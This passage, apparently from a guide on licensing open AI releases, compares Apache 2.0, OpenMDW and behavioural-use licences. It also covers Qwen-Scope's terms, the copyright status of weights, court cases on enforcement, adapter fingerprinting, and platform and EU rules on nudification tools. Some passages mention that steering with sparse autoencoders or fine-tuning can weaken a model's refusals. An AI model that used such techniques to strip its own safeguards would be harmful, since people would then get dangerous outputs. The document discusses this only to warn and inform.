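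The most popular clauses dealt with deception, breaking the law and malware, and the least popular with activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine how a text generator would injure anyone. They name several projects that used the tool's licences, but they don't report how many of the 308 licences were attached to a published file.

The tool wouldn't suit the lab very well because the lab would have to attach all ten mandatory clauses to a page of code that compares fractions. The clauses come from an analysis of existing RAILs, most of which cover large general-purpose models.

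### The dispute over restrictions

McDuff and colleagues trace the Open Source Initiative's objection to limits on use to the four freedoms of free software: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to pass it on and to share modified versions. A licence that forbids even one purpose limits the first freedom.

A programmer who finds an Apache-licensed file also doesn't have to ask whether a particular use is acceptable, or whether the file's restrictions will clash with those on another file. This problem arose with Dolma, a dataset for training language models, which was first released under a licence with behavioural restrictions. Its developers then switched to a licence without them, which allowed them to release OLMo, a family of models trained on the data, under Apache 2.0.

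McDuff and Contractor, who co-wrote the paper, helped to devise RAILs. The paper still accepts that the restrictions contradict the four freedoms and that fears about confusion and slower research are justified. It replies that the clauses are an option for publishers who want them, and a sizable minority evidently do. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation has also said it prefers very open models whose licences prohibit unethical use.

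McDuff and colleagues expect standard wording to reduce the confusion. Most of the restrictions they found come from a list of about 25, and the engineering body IEEE has published a standard that could make the wording more uniform. That would help a company that has to read 40 licences, but it wouldn't satisfy somebody who objects to the restrictions themselves.

Some publishers seem undecided about use restrictions. Stable Diffusion began under a RAIL, moved to an open source licence and then went back to a RAIL. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model and released R1 under the MIT licence.

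The lab doesn't have to settle the argument. It roughly estimates that the adapter will lead to 54 dishonest exam results a year, which is a weak reason to make every teacher and company read an unfamiliar licence.

### OpenMDW

Apache 2.0 is a software licence, but a model release may also contain weights, data and documentation, which other kinds of rights may cover. The Linux Foundation's *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* (listed in ScanCode LicenseDB) addresses this by letting recipients "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights in them. "Model Materials" means the models and all related data, documentation and software that the publisher supplies under the agreement.

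OpenMDW doesn't limit use. Anyone who passes the materials on must keep the licence text and original notices, and LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation group behind the licence, describes these as the only substantive conditions. Arcee AI told users there were no "field-of-use restrictions" when it announced the new licence for a family of language models in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*.

The Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence in May 2026, and Nvidia promised to use it for future releases in four model families. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a post on the licence's own blog, Cross (2026) counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by the end of August. Nvidia published 30 of the 48.

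In August the Foundation also asked the Open Source Initiative to approve version 1.1. The request, *For Approval*, says that some people found it complicated to work out which licence belonged on which part of a model release. Chestek (2026), a lawyer, objected in the same email thread that if a publisher bundles somebody else's MIT-licensed package with a model, OpenMDW's terms, including its termination provision, would apply to that package too. Dolan (2026) replied for the Foundation that publishers can grant only the rights they have, and that OpenMDW doesn't relicense other people's code.

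The lab keeps Apache 2.0 for everything, because changing the licence would do nothing about misuse and far more developers already know Apache 2.0. It could reasonably use OpenMDW for its adapter, its SAEs and the SAE labels, but Apache 2.0 would be simpler for the verifier, which may contain borrowed code.

### Reading Qwen's "Caution"

The "Caution" on the *Qwen-Scope* model cards is useful mostly as an example of what to avoid when drafting terms for SAEs. It prohibits using "interpretability tools for non-scientific research purposes" to interfere with what a model can do. Presumably this means any purpose other than scientific research.

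Suppose a bank uses a Qwen model to answer English-speaking customers, and the model sometimes replies in Chinese. The bank suppresses the feature for Chinese text, as the Qwen team did in its own demonstration. The bank isn't doing research and it has interfered with a capability, so on a plain reading it has broken the rule. Yet the same model card lists "steerable inference control" as a suggested use. In its announcement of the SAEs, Alibaba Cloud also promotes this kind of control, along with training and optimising models, without mentioning any limits.

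The prohibition covers interpretability tools in general, not just Qwen's files, and Alibaba has no authority over tools that other people made.

The card also forbids people to "fabricate, generate, and disseminate" information that is harmful because it offends against public order, morality or "socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content. A user in Brazil may not know what socialist core values rule out. It is also unclear whether research is exempt, for example when a researcher steers a model into writing insults in order to train a filter. Alibaba Cloud itself describes using the SAEs to create extra examples for features of toxic text. If the drafters meant the "and" before "disseminate" literally, the ban may not cover people who keep the results to themselves.

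The card gives "the project owner" the right of final interpretation, without naming the owner. Violators lose their authorisation automatically. The bank would have to guess how somebody at Alibaba interprets the rule, and if it guessed wrong, it could lose its authorisation without being told.

It is also unclear how the Caution fits the licence. The metadata on the card for *Qwen-Scope*'s 30-billion-parameter model lists the licence as "other", named "qwen", rather than Apache 2.0, and links to a LICENSE file. The licence would have to include or refer to the Caution for it to work as a licence term.

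Alibaba's general Qwen licence from September 2024 has no list of forbidden uses. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024) reproduces the copy that came with an older language model. It defines the user as someone who may use the materials "for any purpose and in any field of use". Alibaba can choose to end the agreement if the user breaches its terms, whereas termination under the Caution is automatic. A publisher who combined this licence with the Caution would give users two incompatible sets of rules.

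The Qwen-Scope paper repeats the Caution and puts a gentler sentence before it, in which the team "strongly urge" people not to use the SAEs or Qwen's models in ways that violate human ethical values. Placing this request next to the Caution's prohibition makes it harder to tell how seriously the team means either.

### A statement that forbids nothing

Carlos4869 (2026), in *REINS-SAE*, took a much simpler approach. The release contains 56 SAEs for two small Qwen3.5 models, licensed under Apache 2.0, and accompanies a paper on steering models towards refusal. A short section of the card on intended use describes the SAEs as research artefacts for analysing features and reproducing the paper's experiments, and warns against treating them as "a general safety system". The card also warns that good reconstruction scores don't establish what a feature means or whether it is safe.

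None of this conflicts with the licence, because the card describes what the SAEs are for without forbidding other uses. The bank could use them and would know not to rely on them for safety. Knowing that is more useful than knowing that an unnamed owner disapproves of incendiary content.

The card doesn't mention the obvious risk that steering in the opposite direction may weaken refusals, though one more sentence would have covered it. About a seventh of the training text came from two safety datasets, so these SAEs may be unusually good at finding features linked to refusal.

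### A request for the lab's release

The lab writes a note in the same spirit and puts it in the README of each repository:

> These files are under Apache 2.0, and the requests in this note don't add to or change that licence. We made the adapter for practising mathematics. It gets more than a third of exam problems wrong, so please check its answers. Please don't use it to cheat. The verifier checks only the final answer, so please don't use it to mark students' exams. Steering with the sparse autoencoders can weaken a model's refusals, so please test each setting on dangerous requests before you let other people use the model. If you share a changed version, please explain what you changed and how you tested it. You can report problems to the address below.

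The opening is for cautious readers, often company lawyers, who need to know whether the note creates any duties. Without it, they might mistake a polite request for a condition.

Using "please" five times is a little monotonous, but "must" or "prohibited" would contradict the first paragraph, and "authorised" would suggest that people need the lab's permission for things Apache 2.0 already allows.

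Most of the requests come with a reason based on the lab's own tests. The request about cheating doesn't, because the reason is obvious. The stated reasons also help readers judge uses that the note doesn't mention. For example, a teacher who knows that the verifier ignores the working in a solution can see that it is a poor choice for marking homework.

The lab doesn't ask people to limit themselves to research, because it wants students to use the adapter and doesn't mind if a company sells a tutoring service based on it. It also leaves out weapons, terrorism and the other subjects that usually appear in these lists. An adapter that solves 63% of exam problems has little to do with any of them, and twenty lines about them would make it harder to find the warning about steering, which people are most likely to need.

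The request about changed versions goes slightly beyond the licence, which requires only a notice that somebody changed the file.

The lab puts the unedited standard text of Apache 2.0 in the LICENSE file, enters the same licence in the metadata, and clicks the licence link on the model card to check that it works. In *license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)*, a user reported that the card for a Qwen coding model named Apache 2.0 but linked to a file that didn't exist. The metadata and the LICENSE file can also name different licences, as they did at times for a Chinese model mentioned in the OpenMDW count by cross.

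### A binding alternative

A lab that wants to forbid some uses of a riskier file outright has to replace Apache 2.0, because adding a policy next to it produces the casino problem. Chae and colleagues offer a rewritten Apache 2.0 as a starting point. Their new section 10 requires users to obey the law and follow an attached use policy, for which they borrow Meta's Llama 4 policy. After a material breach, the licensor can end the licence immediately.

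If the invented lab wanted binding terms for its adapter and SAEs, it could write something much shorter and build the rest of a licence around it:

> 1. You may use, change and share these files only if you keep to the limits below.
> 2. You may not use the files, or a changed version of them, to (a) answer questions in an exam that forbids software help, or (b) weaken a model's refusals and then offer that model to other people without telling them.
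> 3. If you share the files or a changed version, you must include this licence and require recipients to keep to the same limits.
> 4. If you break a limit, we may end your permission by writing to you. If it is your first breach and you stop within 30 days of our message, your permission continues.
> 5. If a limit has more than one reasonable meaning, the narrower meaning applies.

Clause 1 makes the permission conditional from the start. Chae and colleagues leave the word "irrevocable" in section 2 of their licence, so section 10 has to override it. The lab would delete the word instead.

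Clause 2 describes actions, because wording like "content that may harm" forces users to predict how readers will react. Limit (a) depends on the exam's own rules, so practice papers and open-book exams that allow software are fine. Limit (b) lets researchers weaken a model's refusals, study the result, and publish the model if they label it. This won't stop anyone from openly sharing an unrestricted model, but many already exist, and the lab is more worried about teachers who don't know what has changed.

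The lab leaves out two terms that Chae and colleagues include. The first applies their policy to the model's outputs, which would attach licence terms to a worked solution on a classroom handout. The second requires users to obey all applicable laws. Users have to do that anyway, and the lab doesn't want the power to cancel a tutoring company's licence because the company filed its accounts late.

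Clause 3 is meant to keep the limits attached when someone makes a copy, because they would be of little use otherwise. Licence drift will probably still remove them from many copies.

Clause 4 gives people a warning and time to stop, unlike Qwen's automatic termination. Chae and colleagues' section 10 applies to users who "are found to be" in breach, without specifying who decides this. Under clause 5, the lab bears the consequences if it has drafted a limit badly, which is the opposite of a right of final interpretation.

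The verifier would stay under Apache 2.0 because neither limit applies to it. For the other files, the lab would have to give the licence its own name, list it as "other" in the metadata and stop describing the files as open source. The lab might also lose exemptions that some laws give to open source models. It would probably need a gate that makes people agree to the terms before downloading.

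## What a licensor could enforce in court

To enforce binding terms in court, a lab has to identify the user and show that it owns a right in the file, that the terms bind the user, and that the user broke them. It also has to ask for a remedy worth having. If it had a 70% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, and the steps were independent, it would succeed at all five about 17% of the time.

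Suppose a company sells a program for cheating in offline exams. The program contains the lab's adapter, the lab's verifier and a steering vector for shorter answers, which the company computed from the lab's SAEs. The company removed the notices and doesn't include a copy of the licence. Because the lab released everything under Apache 2.0 with only a non-binding request for responsible use, it can sue only over the missing notices and licence. If it had released the adapter and SAEs under the binding use terms instead, it could also sue over the cheating.

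### Who owns trained weights

Copyright would be the lab's most useful right because it applies even to people who have never dealt with the lab. But US copyright protects only original works by human authors, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that trained weights probably don't qualify.

Henderson and Lemley start from the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated text and images. The Office won't register material that a machine produced without a human's creative control. It compares a prompt to a customer's instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to paint the picture. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model is similar, because developers choose the data and the method but the training process sets the parameters. In the invented release, somebody chose rank 16 and a set of mathematics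 problems, and the training process then determined the values of all 9.4 million of the adapter's parameters.

Weights are also functional. US copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, however someone expresses them, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. This would be an obstacle to copyright protection even if a person had chosen every number.

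The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. US courts have protected object code since the 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it. Weights are also long strings of numbers, and people who take them usually copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program that somebody wrote, so it preserves the programmer's choices, whereas training does not translate a written program into weights.

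Another reply is that choosing the training data takes creativity. US law can protect a creative selection of material even if the person who selected it doesn't own the items. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping most of the internet counts as creative selection. They add that a copyright in the dataset would extend to the model only if the two were substantially similar, which is rare.

This reply is stronger for some adapters than for large models. If a novelist wrote 500 comic dialogues and trained an adapter on them until the model could recite them, the file would arguably contain the novelist's work. Henderson and Lemley consider a similar claim and expect AI companies to avoid it, because writers suing those companies say the same about their books, a concern the novelist wouldn't share. But the lab's adapter was trained on a verifier's scores, so it contains little of anyone's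 writing.

The licensor's claim over the SAEs is even weaker, because the lab chose only the number of features and how many could be active at once. Training then adjusted everything else to reduce the reconstruction error.

In 2026, Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and they also thought protection unlikely. Henderson and Lemley's argument is persuasive, but it applies guidance about text and pictures to a different kind of file, so a judge might not accept it.

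### Code and labels

Copyright in the verifier is much easier to enforce, because a person wrote it and courts protect computer programs. The protection is thin because it covers the programmer's code but not the idea that equal numbers should get equal marks, and there are a limited number of ways to write that comparison. The company in the example probably infringed by copying the whole file. If it had read the file and written its own version, the lab would have had little basis for a claim.

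The lab probably has no copyright in most of the SAE labels. A language model wrote them, so the Copyright Office's guidance applies directly, and most are also too short to protect. The lab owns the copyright in its README, but that gives it no control over the files the README describes.

### Outside the United States

The answer may differ in other countries. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about weights under Canadian and EU law. But the UK's 1988 copyright act defined the author of some computer-generated works as whoever arranged their creation. A lab could try to apply that rule to weights, but it would first have to persuade a court that a file of parameters is the kind of work the act covers.

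The EU also has a separate right that protects databases made with substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data, even if no creativity was involved. The United States has no equivalent. This right fits model weights poorly, because training creates the numbers rather than collecting them, and a single parameter means nothing by itself. It would fit a large collection of mathematics problems better.

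### Conditions and promises

A licensor cannot enforce a right against a use that the licence already permits. The leading US ruling on open source terms is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

Robert Jacobsen managed a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let people change and distribute the files "provided that" they met certain requirements. Matthew Katzer's company allegedly copied some of the files into a competing product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what it had changed. The trial court thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, and refused to order the company to stop.

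The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, disagreed. It decided that "provided that" created conditions, which limit the permission itself, rather than covenants, which are promises a user makes in return for permission. Someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission and infringes copyright, but someone who breaks a covenant still has permission, so the owner can sue only under contract law.

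The judges also rejected Katzer's argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because the software was free. The notices sent people back to the project, where some might help improve it. They returned the case to the trial court to reconsider the order.

Section 4 of Apache 2.0 also introduces its requirements with "provided that". The company that sells the cheating program has ignored those requirements, so it has probably infringed the copyright in the verifier. The same applies to the adapter and SAEs only if copyright covers their weights.

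A limit on the purpose of use is harder to make into a condition. Henderson and Lemley explain that some courts treat a breach as infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. They cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which World of Warcraft players had agreed not to use bots. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and several other western states, treated that term as only a promise. It reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

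The first clause of the lab's alternative licence makes permission depend on keeping to the licence's limits. A court that followed *MDY* might still treat the exam limit as a promise, because cheating in an exam is more like running a bot than copying a file. The clause that requires people to pass the licence on is more likely to be treated as a condition, because it concerns distribution. Most restrictions in RAILs have the same problem as the exam limit, even when they apply to code that is certainly protected by copyright.

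### Who has agreed to the terms

A promise binds only someone who has made it. In the Second Circuit's *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation* (2002), users had clicked a button to download the free program SmartDownload. The page invited them to review and agree to a licence, but they had to scroll below the button to see the invitation. When some of them sued Netscape over alleged monitoring, the company tried to enforce the licence's arbitration clause.

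The court held that the users hadn't agreed to the terms. A reasonably careful person wouldn't have known about them before clicking "Download", and that click doesn't signal agreement to terms that nobody has pointed out.

Most of these users had also installed Netscape's browser, and had to click "Yes" to its licence first. They accepted that this licence bound them, but it didn't help Netscape because it covered the browser and not SmartDownload. A lab that uses a click-through form should therefore name in it every file the terms cover. If the form mentioned only the adapter, someone who clicked it could fairly say they had promised nothing about the SAEs.

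In *Specht*, the court refused to enforce terms that users did not have to click to accept. Chae and colleagues cite the case for nearly the opposite point, that clickwrap (terms a user must click to accept) is unenforceable. A lab that relied on their citation might wrongly conclude that a tick box is useless.

Henderson and Lemley also cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which is a better example of their point. The bookseller linked to its terms on every page of its website, close to the checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit held that this arrangement, which lawyers call browsewrap, was not enough by itself to bind a customer who hadn't read the terms. Henderson and Lemley describe a third type, the sign-in wrap, in which a notice near a button tells users that they agree to the terms by continuing. A 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling placed it between the other two.

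It isn't hard to form a contract online. Henderson and Lemley observe that most US courts will enforce terms if the site gives conspicuous notice of them, and they think this is too generous to companies. A gate on Hugging Face with a tick box would probably be enough, but a paragraph halfway down a README probably wouldn't be, especially for someone who downloads the adapter with a line of code and never opens the page.

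Unofficial copies are a bigger problem. One of the users in *Specht*, Michael Fagan, said he had got SmartDownload from another company's website, which offered only a link to "more information". The Second Circuit held that the terms didn't bind him either. Anyone who downloads an unofficial copy of the lab's adapter is in a similar position. Even if the person who made the copy had clicked to accept the terms, the lab would have a contract with that person, not with everyone who downloaded the copy.

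Under copyright, someone who copies a protected file needs permission, whether or not they have seen or agreed to the licence. But whether copyright protects weights is uncertain. If it doesn't, a stranger who finds the adapter on another site doesn't need the lab's permission to copy it and hasn't promised the lab anything.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even someone who clicked "I agree" may have a defence. US contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley point out that this can happen even when the material has no copyright. Otherwise a company could use a contract to recreate ownership rights that Congress decided not to give it.

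Courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides licence terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence that came in the box. It reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only the people who make it. Many other courts have followed that decision.

The appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law pre-empted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. Two years later, a California judge rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected and sold public posts, because the judge thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

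Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce responsible-use terms than terms against copying or competition. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy, which is not what copyright is for. They still expect serious challenges, particularly if more judges follow the reasoning in the X case.

The lab has a strong claim to enforce the duty to keep its notices on the verifier, which has copyright. Its claim is weak for the adapter, because without copyright the duty would have to rest on a contract, and courts are most likely to override contracts that control copying. The limit on exam cheating is weak as a copyright condition but plausible as a contractual promise, because it concerns what people do with the file, not whether they copy it.

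### A README that forbids what Apache 2.0 permits

Chae and colleagues concede that Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly prohibit limits on use, but argue that it "leaves no doctrinal room" for such limits. The text of the licence only partly supports their argument.

The grant in section 2 of Apache 2.0 is subject to the rest of the licence, so calling it unconditional is slightly too strong, but none of the other terms limits the purposes for which the work can be used. A publisher can't add to the redistribution conditions in section 4 by putting more terms in the README. Section 4 does let people put their own terms on their modifications, so someone who modifies the lab's release can add limits to their own version, but not to the original.

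Section 9 of Apache 2.0 covers warranties and doesn't support their argument. They may have been thinking of section 9 of the GNU General Public License, version 3, under which people don't have to accept that licence to receive or run a copy. The mistake barely weakens their argument, because the grant in section 2 of Apache 2.0 is broad enough on its own.

They are probably right about an ordinary README. Suppose the lab had written "You must not use these files to cheat in exams" in its README and then sued the company. The company would point out that the LICENSE file and the licence field on the page both list Apache 2.0. The lab could reply that the licence and the README together form one custom licence. That argument would be more plausible if the LICENSE file mentioned the README, but courts often interpret an unclear document against whoever drafted it, in this case the lab.

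Someone who received the files without the README would have an even simpler defence. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives every recipient permission directly from the lab, regardless of what the person who passed on the files left out.

The lab could still restrict use through a separate contract, because Apache 2.0 has no clause that makes it the entire agreement between the parties. Chae and colleagues go too far if they mean that no limit could ever accompany the licence. For example, the lab could pay a school to test the adapter and have the school promise in a signed contract not to allow it in exams. If the school broke that promise, it would keep its copyright permission, but the lab could sue for breach of contract. The lab would have to offer something in return for the promise, such as payment or technical help, because the school can already download the files for free.

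### Proving a breach

The lab next has to prove that the company used its files and broke a term. McDuff and colleagues, who support behavioural restrictions, concede that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Open source developers look for breaches by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and following up reports. A scan can find the lab's verifier inside another program, but it is less likely to show what that program is for.

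It is often possible to show where a file came from. A fingerprint is a pattern that links a model to its source, and the lab can get one for its adapter with simple arithmetic. Suppose the company merged the adapter into the base model and sells the result. For each matrix the adapter changed, the lab subtracts the base model's weights $W$ from the company's weights $W'$. It then compares the difference, $V = W' - W$, with its own update, $U = BA$:

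$$s = \frac{\sum_{ij} U_{ij} V_{ij}}{\lVert U \rVert \, \lVert V \rVert}$$

If the company changed nothing else, $V$ matches $U$ apart from rounding, and $s$ is close to 1. If further training added an unrelated change of the same size as $U$, $s$ would fall to about 0.71. For two random updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $s$ would typically be within about 0.0002 of zero. Real adapters aren't random, and two that learned mathematics from similar problems might resemble each other, so the lab should run the same comparison on a few adapters that other people trained before it accuses anyone.

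This works only if the lab can get the company's weights. If the company ran the model on its own computers and sold access through a website, the lab would see only the answers. It might recognise a pattern in them, such as ending each solution with "Answer:", but many other models do that.

The verifier's mistakes can help identify copies of it. Version 1.0 gave full marks to "Answer: ." when the reference answer was missing. If the company's program had the same odd fault, the match would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

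Use of an SAE is much harder to detect. Someone who only reads features leaves no trace in the model's output. The lab could compare the company's steering vector with the directions in the SAE's decoder, but a close match would be weak evidence, because the company could have found a similar direction without an SAE.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text that a model generates. The program that picks each word usually adds it, so someone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. McDuff and colleagues think that fingerprints and watermarks may eventually help track breaches, but they don't present either as a working solution.

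Neither method can usually show why someone used a model. A worked solution to an equation looks the same whether a student is practising or cheating. Henderson and Lemley similarly note that phishing emails can be identical to harmless ones. The lab would need other evidence, such as advertisements, messages or an exam board's records.

The company's advertisements would show what its program is for, but the lab worded its alternative licence poorly. The licence forbids using the files to "answer questions in an exam that forbids software help", which the students do, not the company. The company has broken the clause about passing on the licence, but to blame it for the cheating, the lab would have to show that the company was responsible for its customers' actions. A limit on selling exam-cheating services would have been easier to enforce.

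### Finding the user and getting something useful

The lab could fairly easily find a company that takes payments. It would have more trouble finding a student who uses the adapter to cheat at home, and would probably never learn of the cheating. If the lab required users to register before downloading the adapter, it would have a list of usernames and email addresses, and a US court can order a website to disclose the information it holds about an account. Those details may still be false, or the user may live in a country where a US judgment is of little use.

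If the lab wins its copyright claim over the verifier, the court can order the company to stop distributing it. A US lab has to register its copyright before it sues. If it registers early enough, it can also ask for statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work, without proving a loss. But the company could meet its future obligations by adding the notices and a copy of Apache 2.0 to its program, and then go on selling the verifier to students who want to cheat.

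Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and the lab has lost nothing measurable, since it gave the adapter away. Jacobsen had the same difficulty, and both sides in his case admitted that contract damages might be impossible to calculate. The Federal Circuit thought that open source terms might be meaningless if owners couldn't get an order to stop the breach. When it ruled, courts in California presumed that a copyright owner who was likely to win would suffer irreparable harm, which made such orders easier to get. The opinion cites doubt that this presumption could survive a 2006 Supreme Court decision, so the lab shouldn't rely on it.

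An order against the company might not achieve much, because the company could reproduce the adapter for $300 or switch to another offline maths model.

Other laws are unlikely to help the licensor. US law forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, but openly published weights have no lock. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting round a model's safeguards isn't circumvention under that law. Getting round them is also unlikely to count as hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't break the main federal anti-hacking law just by misusing their access. Someone who uses the SAEs to suppress refusals already has the whole model, and Henderson and Lemley make the same point about people who remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The lab couldn't claim the files as trade secrets either, because it published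 them.

### Whether anyone has enforced a behavioural-use clause

Nobody seems to have enforced responsible-use terms in court. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had tried, and the only penalties they knew of were account suspensions. Chae and colleagues cited no such case when they discussed enforcement a year later.

Developers have had breaches to sue over. Henderson and Lemley note that licences for Stable Diffusion's image models almost always contain terms that would rule out sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people have made such images with these models, yet no developer has sued them. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted its first Llama model in 2023, but it eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. That dispute was about copying, not how anyone used the model.

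Cost may deter some developers from suing to enforce their terms, though the largest can afford lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suggest that a developer also might not want to win. Many AI companies have trained on material from websites whose terms forbid it. If one of these companies persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly, those websites could use the ruling against it. If it lost, its own terms could look worthless. A small lab with permissively licensed data has less to fear from a precedent, but it also has less money for a lawsuit.

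The table ranks some terms by how likely a US court is to enforce them. The ratings are rough judgements for cases where the lab has found the user and can prove the breach.

| Term | Verifier | Adapter and SAEs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named tester's signed promise not to share files before release | Good | Fairly good | The lab can't recall a leaked copy or bind the people who receive it |
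| Apache 2.0's duty to pass on notices and the licence | Good | Poor, unless weights have copyright | The user can add the notices and carry on |
| A clicked promise not to do one specific thing, such as sell exam-cheating services | Fair | Fair | It binds only the person who clicked, and the lab has little loss to claim |
| The same limit in a custom licence that users don't have to click | Fairly poor | Poor | A court may treat it as a promise that the user never made |
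| A clicked promise not to generate "harmful" content | Poor | Poor | The wording is too vague to prove a breach |
| A ban on using the files to build a competing product | Poor | Very poor | Copyright law may override it, and it may breach competition law |
| A prohibition in the README beside Apache 2.0 | Very poor | Very poor | The licence already permits the use |
| A polite request in the README | None | None | It doesn't create a duty |

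## Enforcement by hosting platforms, regulators and prosecutors

A hosting site can delete a file without proving that anyone owns the weights or agreed to the licence. Regulators and prosecutors have more to prove, but they don't depend on the licence either. Apache 2.0 gives people the lab's permission to use a file, but that permission doesn't exempt them from the law.

The newest of these rules mostly concern sexual images of real people and of children. The lab's mathematics adapter falls well outside them, so an image adapter is a better example for much of this section.

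### What the hosts forbid

Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and anything that breaks the law, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside summary of the rules. Uploaders must also reduce the risk of misuse before they post anything that people could use to generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material, even if they don't intend that use. The site can remove files and suspend or close accounts, and people who disagree with a decision can complain to its legal team.

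GitHub, where the lab might put its verifier, has a similar rule for code. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy prohibits projects that are designed for, or "suggest in any way", the use of AI to make child abuse images, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project in context, including how its developers configured and marketed it. It could therefore accept image-editing code with one README and delete the same code with another, even if neither README has legal force as a licence term.

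Users can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on its page by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writing a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so a woman reporting an adapter that imitates her should leave out private details. The report may also draw attention to the file. Copyright complaints go through a separate channel, which the lab could use if somebody reposted its verifier without the notices. It would have a weaker case if the same happened to the adapter.

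A platform that bans certain content still has to find the files that break its rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which were on the site under explicit file names despite its rule on consent.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are small applications that let visitors run a model in a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) studied popular Spaces and some that the investigators had created. Of the requests monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces audited showed any evidence of safeguards. The OECD incident entry *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that seven of nine image-editing tools produced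 fake nudes without users having to bypass a safeguard.

These figures cover a selection of image tools, so they can't be generalized to the whole site. They are still fairly damning, because a host can switch off a Space and end everyone's access at once, whereas it has much less control over a downloaded file.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai's ban on models of real people shows that payment processors can push a host to act. The site had already prohibited several kinds of sexual content under pressure from processors, and had stopped people earning money from real people's likenesses, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It then lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai planned to pause card payments from 23 May 2025, after which users couldn't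 buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

On 22 May, the day before the pause, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. A mirror of the announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, however innocent the image. Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files.

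Civitai also gave new laws in the United States and Europe as a reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The timing suggests that the payment companies mattered more. They could threaten Civitai's income within days, without anyone having to prove in court that a particular file had harmed someone. They would have less influence over the invented lab, which gives its files away.

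Many of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face despite the ban. 404 Media found that the website listing the new copies let visitors search by a file's name, old link or checksum. Checksums, which are used to verify legitimate files, can therefore also help people find banned ones. Hosts could use the same checksums to block identical uploads, but changing a single byte of a file would get it past this block.

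### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems for making child abuse images or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records three new provisions in Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a summary of the political deal behind them, describes what they prohibit:

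- putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content;
- putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- using a system, as a deployer, to create it.

The content can be images, video or audio, so a model that produces only text is outside the ban. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that if a system has some other purpose, the ban applies only where such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A general image model that somebody once tricked into producing a nude is probably outside the ban, unlike one that produces a nude every time a user asks.

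It is less clear how the ban applies to a bare adapter. The Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which becomes a system only with other parts, such as an interface. Someone who uploads only a LoRA can argue that the file is at most a piece of a model, but they can't make that argument if they put it in a web application. The maker of an adapter whose only purpose is to undress people would be unwise to rely on this distinction.

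It is also unclear what counts as a reasonable precaution for open weights. A filter in the accompanying code does little, because a user can delete it in a minute. Removing sexual images from the training data works better because it weakens every copy's ability to generate them, although a later adapter can restore that ability. In April, before the ban was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable for other people's misuse or jailbreaks. The test for general-purpose tools is partly in line with that position, but regulators still have to decide which precautions are enough.

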